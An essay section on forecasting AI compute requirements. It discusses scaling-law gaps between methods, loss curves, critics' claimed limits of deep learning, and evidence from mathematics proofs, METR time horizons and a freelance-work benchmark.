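Cotra's training formula uses the same size factor for every ability, easy or hard. If the true factor rises with difficulty, an estimate based on today's models is too low for more capable ones, and a 10 percent probability of requirements beyond the evolution anchor may be too low as well. Researchers can check whether the gap between two artificial methods grows by training each at several sizes and plotting error against compute. Nobody can yet do the same for the brain, but comparisons between artificial methods show what a growing gap looks like and how it can mislead a forecaster.

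### Reading a gap off two curves

A language model's error usually measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 10 percent chance would have a loss of 2.3.

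No model can get the loss on real text down to zero, because writers could have continued in more than one way. The part that no predictor could remove is the irreducible loss. In a typical scaling law, the rest falls as a power of the training compute, C:

Loss − irreducible loss = A × C⁻ᵇ

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. A sets its height and b sets its slope. The horizontal distance between two lines gives how many times more compute the weaker method needs to reach the same error. If both methods have the same b, the lines are parallel and this multiple is the same at every target error. Otherwise, it changes with the target.

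For example, suppose two methods have the same error at 10²⁰ FLOP. The better one halves its error with every hundredfold increase in compute, while the weaker one needs twice as many orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase.

| Error | Better method | Weaker method | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
| 1/2 | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 |
| 1/4 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10,000 |
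| 1/8 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10³² FLOP | 1,000,000 |

With 10²⁴ FLOP each, the weaker method has only twice the error of the better one but needs 10,000 times as much compute to catch up, so comparing errors can make the gap look too small. Small experiments can be even more misleading, because the lines cross. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the method that does worse at 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 30 percent less error than the other.

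A curve can also flatten out above the other one, at an error that no amount of compute will reduce. This is hard to see from a short stretch of the curve. Suppose one method's error starts at 1 and falls by 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, without limit. A second method's error also starts at 1, but 0.6 of it is permanent and the remaining 0.4 shrinks by 25 percent each time. After two tenfold increases, the errors are 0.81 and about 0.83, close enough for noise to hide the difference. After ten, they are 0.35 and 0.62.

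Even a clearly flat loss curve doesn't prove that the method has its own limit, since the loss may have reached the irreducible level that all methods share. To show that the limit is specific to the method, we need another predictor that gets a lower loss on the same text.

### Word counts, recurrent networks and transformers

Before neural networks took over, a typical language model counted how often each word followed each sequence of four words in a large collection of text. More text can reduce such a model's error only down to a certain level. Suppose a sentence begins "The keys that I left on the kitchen table". The next word is more likely to be "are" than "is", but only because of "keys", which isn't among the last four words. More text gives the model a better estimate of what usually follows "on the kitchen table", but its predictions still can't take the plural subject into account.

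Giving the model a longer context lowers the floor but requires far more data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each extra word of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by 10,000. Most of these never occur, so the real increase is smaller, but the model still runs out of examples quickly. Lengthening the context therefore replaces a gap that no amount of compute can close with one that takes a growing multiple of compute to close. Neural networks avoid much of this problem because they represent similar words with similar numbers, so what they learn about a kitchen table also helps with a kitchen counter.

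In 2013 Ciprian Chelba and colleagues released a benchmark of about a billion words. A counting model with a four-word context had a perplexity of 67.6 on it, meaning the next word was about as hard to predict as a choice among 67.6 equally likely words. In 2016 Rafal Józefowicz and colleagues lowered the perplexity to 30.0 with a single neural model. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the results show a gap but not how it changes with the amount of text.

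The neural model of 2016 was recurrent. It read one word at a time and stored what it kept from earlier words in a fixed-size memory. The most successful recurrent design was the LSTM (long short-term memory). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers. But they gained little from context beyond the first hundred tokens or so, while the transformers kept improving over a passage of about a thousand. Larger LSTMs therefore fell further behind. The comparison plotted loss against parameters, so it didn't directly show how many times more compute the LSTMs would need to match the transformers.

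Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more compute an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same error. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the irreducible part. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The researchers extended the trend lines to the compute budgets of 2017 and estimated a gap of about 77 times.

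In the same test, an older transformer without four later improvements, such as better ways of encoding word order, produced a line nearly parallel to the modern one's, so the gap between them stayed nearly constant with scale. The choice between two common procedures for adjusting the weights also made a fixed difference. Most of the changes tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a total reduction of 21.7 times, but the actual total was 7.9 times.

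So most improvements shifted the line sideways, and the move to transformers also changed its slope. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, as did an earlier study on speech that they mention. They also mention earlier studies that found little change in slope between designs.

The tests used very small models, and the larger gaps are extrapolated from them. Subtracting the same 1.9 from both curves also assumes that the LSTM has no floor of its own. If its fixed memory imposes one, as Kaplan's result on long passages might suggest, the gap at large scale would be bigger than the extrapolated one. Either way, a forecaster who measured the LSTM's shortfall on small models and assumed it was constant would have greatly underestimated the compute the LSTM needed at scale.

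But LSTMs and transformers are both deep learning architectures. When LSTMs fell behind, researchers replaced them with transformers, which they trained in much the same way. Evidence that today's transformers fall further behind the brain as tasks get harder would be a serious problem for forecasts based on transformers, but it wouldn't show that deep learning in general has the same limitation.

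### What this does to effective compute

Effective compute applies the same efficiency multiplier to training runs of every size, so it works when the scaling lines are parallel but not when they diverge.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used a single multiplier for the transformer, but acknowledged that this could understate the benefit if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that line of research put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. Their own experiments and estimates from the literature gave a gain of less than 100 times for small training runs. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets raised the gain to 3,360 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 percent of that came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a gain of 352 times, and a better balance between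 model size and data, a gain of 3.7 times.

Scaling laws fitted to small models can give the wrong advice for larger ones. Kaplan's 2020 paper recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger networks. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which led to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but perform differently at larger ones. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models.

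When the lines diverge, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method used for comparison. In the table above, the multiple rises tenfold whenever the better method's budget rises tenfold. Suppose nobody invents anything new, but budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. An analyst who compares each year's model with the weaker method will conclude that algorithms are improving by a factor of 4.1 each year, while one who compares it with the better method will find no improvement. If budgets then stopped growing, the progress measured by the first analyst would also stop, which forecasters would miss if they extrapolated compute and algorithms as independent trends.

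The size of this distortion depends on how much compute grows between measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, it might find that the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, so he expects the distortion to be small.

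The error could be much larger for biological anchors. Cotra's medium-horizon median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is nearly eight orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training run and assumes the methods of 2020. Converting it to a requirement for today's methods means dividing by an efficiency gain that nobody has measured anywhere near that scale. If performance improves faster with compute under the newer methods, the gain at that scale is larger than the measured one, so the converted requirement is too high. If the newer methods mostly help small models, the converted requirement is too low.

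The same doubt applies to the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, most of which came from better data. Gundlach and colleagues left data selection out of their total because they considered the published estimates of its effect, which run up to threefold, very uncertain. Nobody has established whether the gain from better data changes with scale or stays fixed. Patel and Han couldn't have used loss to find out, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different collections of text, and their benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

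### Why nobody can draw the brain's line

To run this test on the brain, we would need to measure people's error on some task at several levels of training compute, in the same way we measure a network's. We can train a network a hundredth of the size, but we can't scale down a person's brain, so we would have to compare people at different ages. That covers a short range, because the brain's cumulative computation grows only 32-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, between a person's first and thirty-second birthdays. The brain also matures over those years, so we couldn't attribute all the improvement to learning. If evolution counts as training, nearly all the compute came before birth, and childhood covers only a tiny part of the curve, at its end.

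Error in predicting text is also the wrong measure of the gap, because networks surpassed people at it years before they could do most of a person's work. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research asked people to guess the next token in passages from the web, and even quite small language models did better.

We could find out whether the gap grows with scale without knowing how large it is. Estimates of the brain's compute differ by many orders of magnitude, but if the brain runs at a roughly constant rate, an error in that rate moves the human line left or right without changing its slope.

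METR came close to testing this in 2024 by comparing AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, which could include several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts' scores rose more steeply with time, so for those models, extra running compute became a worse substitute for human thinking as the budget grew. But the experiment measured the effect of time spent on a task, not of training, and the models are long out of date. Newer models can work productively for much longer. Repeating the experiment with them would show whether experts' scores still rise more steeply or the point where experts overtake agents has just moved to longer tasks.

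Researchers could also check whether going from 10 million words to 100 million improves a network's grammar as much as it improves a child's. BabyLM has a track for each amount, and a child who hears 15,000 words a day reaches 10 million before the age of two. The test would be only partial, because it would compare the two in data instead of compute, and young children may understand a good deal that they can't yet show in a test.

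Animals provide a much wider range of brain sizes, since a person has nearly 100,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee. If networks fell further behind from insects to mammals to people, that would suggest a growing multiple. But no single test works for a bee, a mouse and a person. None of these substitutes is good enough to give us a slope for the brain, so we can't use them to rule out either a fixed multiple or a growing one.

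### What OpenAI's loss figures add

The newest evidence, OpenAI's record of its models' loss on the company's own code, covers only neural networks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data.

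overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, these correspond to giving the correct token a typical chance of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

Most of the fall came after the end of 2025, when the loss dropped well below the level of around 0.9 that could reasonably have been taken as a floor for transformers. Cotra and Denain put the turning point in February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separated them.

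This is good evidence that the plateau wasn't a limit of the method. It also shows why a floor is hard to identify from a chart with dates on the horizontal axis, like OpenAI's. A flat stretch may only mean that the developer wasn't using much more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the plateau to this, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

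If gw is right, the same models might lie on one smooth line in a plot of loss against compute, and the sudden fall would reflect OpenAI's schedule more than deep learning. Raschka would also like to see the plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, we can't tell whether the newer models moved along the old line or shifted to a parallel or steeper one.

The plateau may also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If a new scheme divides the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 1.01 per token, so the change could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might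 come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows that the loss of its models has also fallen over time. The paper is by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Seeing losses fall at two developers rather than one is better evidence that the method still improves models, but the two use different tokens and test texts, so their losses are hard to compare directly.

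Neither curve shows how much further the loss can fall. At its recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in about five years, which is impossible because code isn't fully predictable. The fall has to slow down, but nobody knows the irreducible loss. If it is 0.6, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error. If it is much lower, the same improvement removed only a small part of that error. A later slowdown could mean that the models had become nearly perfect at predicting this code, even if they were still a long way from matching people at other things.

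### Whether lower loss means human-like ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't require much thought to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a program works. If a better model raises its probability for those tokens from 1 percent to 90 percent, the average loss falls by only 0.0045, about a twentieth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model could lower its loss by more than that by getting better at predicting how programmers indent their code. A large improvement in ability can therefore reduce the loss less than a trivial one does.

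Training after pretraining can also raise a model's ability without lowering the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 149 on a measure of capability, against 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity either, although transformers need such chains for many tasks that require a long series of steps.

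Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect. Ivanov took 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index from the underlying model's loss and the release date. At the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have happened without any fall in loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice to use code. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result would hold for the leading companies' private models.

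Changes in loss and capability also came at different times. Epoch AI found that capability began improving faster on most of its measures around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Progress didn't speed up on one measure, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the trend in broader capability indexes did not change to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which might explain the mismatch. A model with a lower loss might do more with a single token and still gain less from thinking at length.

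Loss is still useful when the developer and training recipe stay the same. Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka finds that it tracks performance strikingly well in practice. But nobody worked out beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky pointed out when OpenAI published its figures. Pachocki has now predicted that more transformative abilities will appear at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, which others can check. If they do appear, we will know more about which abilities to expect at a given loss, but we still won't know where a person belongs on the same scale.

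## Checking the claimed limits against what AI has done

Critics of deep learning have named particular things that networks would fail to do. We can check those predictions against what AI systems have done since, even though we can't measure people on the same scale as OpenAI's loss figures.

### Using an achievement as evidence

A useful check starts with a limit that someone stated before anyone knew the result. An explanation invented afterwards, such as that chess never needed intelligence, fits any outcome. The limit should also cover a class of problems, because a single published riddle and its answer can end up in the next model's training data, and a correct answer then shows very little.

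The next step is to try fresh problems of the same class on newer models. If the models succeed, we need to find out what changed. If the same training method worked with more compute, the gap was a matter of degree, and the extra compute roughly measures its size. If developers had to use a new training method, the critic may have been right about the old one, and extrapolating its compute would have predicted the wrong date. If the model succeeds only with a tool, such as a calculator or a proof checker, the network alone may still have the limit even though the whole system doesn't.

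Developers usually change compute, training and tools together, so it is often unclear which change caused an improvement. The number of failed attempts matters too, because companies mostly announce successes.

### Gary Marcus's tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has published many tests of this kind. In January 2020 he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the openings of short texts to continue. In one, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five, as Scott Alexander recounted in *My Bet* (2022). An early GPT-3 user reran Marcus's examples for *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* and found that the newer model handled all of them well. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained the two in much the same way, so scale probably explains the improvement.

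Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then wrote harder tests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 that a colleague ran for them in August 2020. In an example from their article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis had designed the tests to be difficult and left out those that a game running on GPT-3 had answered sensibly, so the collection shows that GPT-3 could fail at everyday reasoning in many ways, but not how often it did.

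By 2022 newer versions had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists, and Alexander bet that larger models would fix the rest. Besides changing the size of its models, OpenAI had begun training them on human demonstrations and ratings. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models were now more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he and Davis could still find new failures. Davis (2022) published another batch that summer in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. He described it as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, though it included most of what he had tried.

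Neither side had said what failure rate would settle the argument. Marcus was more specific in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet that artificial general intelligence wouldn't arrive by 2029. He listed five things that he expected AI to be unable to do by then, and said he would lose if it managed three:

- follow a film well enough to explain the characters and their motives
- do the same for a novel
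- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI has largely overcome the last of these limits. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This doesn't show that AI can convert arbitrary proofs, but few in the literature are longer or harder to convert. The cook's work looks furthest from what AI can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggled in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars a notable exception.

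Marcus hasn't given up the underlying claim. In a July 2025 essay, he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines networks with explicit rules and programs, because both did better when they could run code. That is a fair point about networks on their own, but it matters less for a compute forecast, because running a short program takes negligible computation compared with running the model that wrote it.

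### What LeCun, Chollet and Sutton said language models lack

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that text could never teach a model some simple facts about the physical world. His example was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He doubted that any text explained this, and said even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. Language models released within the next two years correctly said what would happen to the object, so text evidently contains more physics than he thought.

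LeCun made a more general argument in 2023. Suppose each token a model writes has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer off course, independently of the others. The probability that a 1,000-token answer stays on course is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and it falls exponentially with length. If the argument held, long reasoning would be impossible in practice, however large the network.

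The conclusion changes if the model can detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose it checks its work every 100 tokens and rewrites any stretch that contains an error. Each stretch comes out right 37 percent of the time, so it takes 2.7 tries on average, and the model generates about 2,700 tokens to get 1,000 correct ones. The number of tokens needed then grows in proportion to the answer's length instead of exponentially. Reinforcement learning made models much better at this kind of checking, so a new training method and more compute at run time together overcame the limit. LeCun's arithmetic still applies wherever a model can't detect its own errors.

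LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds models that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. He still considers language models useful but a dead end on the way to human-level AI. His strongest remaining argument is about physical skill, though the record there is mixed. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows the model completing 64.9 percent of simulated robot tasks, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Real kitchens have slippery plates and worn hinges that a simulator may leave out, so this is only weak evidence about how AI would do as a cook. Still, a model family built around language more than doubled its score from one version to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier.

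François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, made a prediction that is easier to check. In 2019 he published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Chollet thought models would do badly because every puzzle has a new rule, so memorised patterns don't help. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent in 2024 despite far more training compute. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute to solve the puzzles.

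OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 wasn't general intelligence. He had been right that just scaling up the older kind of model made almost no progress on his puzzles, but that wasn't a limit of deep learning itself.

Later evidence makes even the narrower claim look temporary. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model without letting it write out its reasoning. The model did much better than earlier ones on ARC-AGI-1, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and on other puzzles that take several steps in a row. The paper estimates that it can answer, half the time, questions that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction had been that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. So the network can now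 do internally some of the reasoning that first required a written chain. We can't tell from the test whether this ability came from extra pretraining or reinforcement learning, or how many similar puzzles OpenAI used in training.

Chollet now runs Ndea, a company that combines deep learning with a search for short programs. He says AI will have reached general intelligence when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard, no single benchmark settles the question, and how long each new one stays hard for AI matters more. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for five years and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months.

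Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say instead of learning to predict what will happen, as an intelligent agent does. He thinks they have no real goals and don't change in response to unexpected events in ordinary use. He calls language models a dead end and expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them.

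Successes in mathematics are only weak evidence against this position. Sutton said in the same interview that mathematics is closer to planning, because the consequences follow from the assumptions, while facts about the world have to come from experience. A better test would be to put a model in an unfamiliar workplace for months and see whether it improves as a new employee does. Models can keep notes, but their weights normally stay fixed after release, so Sutton's description of their learning is still largely correct. Before release, developers now train models on the results of the models' own actions, which is a step towards the method he favours. If he is right, the successor to current models will still be a trained system running on ordinary chips, but the forecast will need a new efficiency estimate.

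### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

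The following month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI has fewer such results in physics, though Anthropic says that its latest model solved two open problems about black holes.

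Computer checking contributed to these results, since a model that can test each step can discard its mistakes. But the constructions came from the network, because a proof checker doesn't produce them.

The Navier–Stokes figures allow a rough estimate of running compute. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of work by a single agent. If each was a simple trillion-parameter model writing 50 tokens a second, it used 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the whole effort used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use that much in ten years. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so the true figure could be far from this. Still, mathematicians had spent much more than ten person-years on the problem, so the estimate gives no sign of deep learning having an enormous handicap in running compute.

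Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz noted that the model had been given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. It made no reported progress on about 90 percent of them, but people hadn't solved those either, so these failures aren't evidence that humans can do something networks can't.

AI may still be limited in choosing which questions to ask. Mordecki thinks that producing new theories or formulating essentially new problems doesn't yet seem to be within AI's reach, but that it is probably a matter of time. Nearly all the celebrated results answer questions that people had posed. A proof checker can reward a correct answer at once, but the value of a theory may not be clear for decades, so the effective horizon for learning to invent theories is far longer. This would explain the weakness even if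 deep learning and the brain don't differ in kind.

### How long a task models can finish

Software gives a more continuous record, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task each model can complete half the time. That 50% success rate is partly an average across different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

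Even Cotra, a forecaster who followed this trend closely, was too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours within weeks of her prediction and had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. She raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

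METR's old tasks could no longer measure such models reliably, so in November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 40 hours takes about three doublings, or 11 months at that rate, which fits the interval between the two models well.

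The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error as large as the difference between one tester and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

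METR's tasks also differ from most work because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By the OpenAI comparison, a model estimated to handle 33-hour tasks would handle one-hour tasks in the company's research.

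Naam finds that this ratio is growing, because the internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark would imply. A fixed ratio of 33 would amount to a delay of 18 months, the time five doublings take at METR's rate. The growing ratio is the best current evidence that the multiple increases with the difficulty of the work, but the data cover only a few months, and the internal horizon kept rising.

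Judgement is a large part of the difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can write a program that marks the answers to either task, so reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from. A network that learns slowly from scarce feedback would produce these results, but so would one that lacked judgement altogether. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether the scores rise as developers collect more expert ratings.

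Very long projects might be easier for AI than their length suggests. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can split a month of programming, and nearly always a project of several years. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a longer project while others did the parts. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

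### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of skills. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, music and data analysis. They took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, so the average project took about 25 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI's work passes if a client would find it at least as good.

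When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on about 99, or 41.3 percent.

| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
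| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better tools account for some of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three models from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had this help, and Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, mostly because Fable 5 costs more per token. Improvements to the models therefore probably explain much of the gain, though we can't tell from the scores whether these came from more compute or from better training.

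On these projects, a model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human's working time increased. Current models can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. The Center's automated judge was easily fooled and passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the human judges passed 6.3 percent.

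The score rose sixteenfold in about a year, so the first result did not show a permanent barrier to professional work. An average can still hide tasks on which no model makes progress, so the results for music transcription and similar projects are worth tracking separately. Even a perfect score would leave much work untested. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with complaints.

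### Comparing training compute with a lifetime

By our central figure for the brain, training GPT-3 took about a third of the computation a brain does in a 32-year lifetime, and training Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes' worth. Training the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI may have taken much more. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, a frontier run in late 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 4,000 lifetimes' worth.

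The ratio depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's FLOP/s | Compute in 32 years | Grok 4's training in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² FLOP | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1/4,000 |

If the bottom figure, which comes from the seven-layer model of a neuron, is right, then the models that now prove famous conjectures would have used a tiny fraction of the computation in one person's brain. This is another reason to doubt that mathematics depends on so much detail in the neurons.

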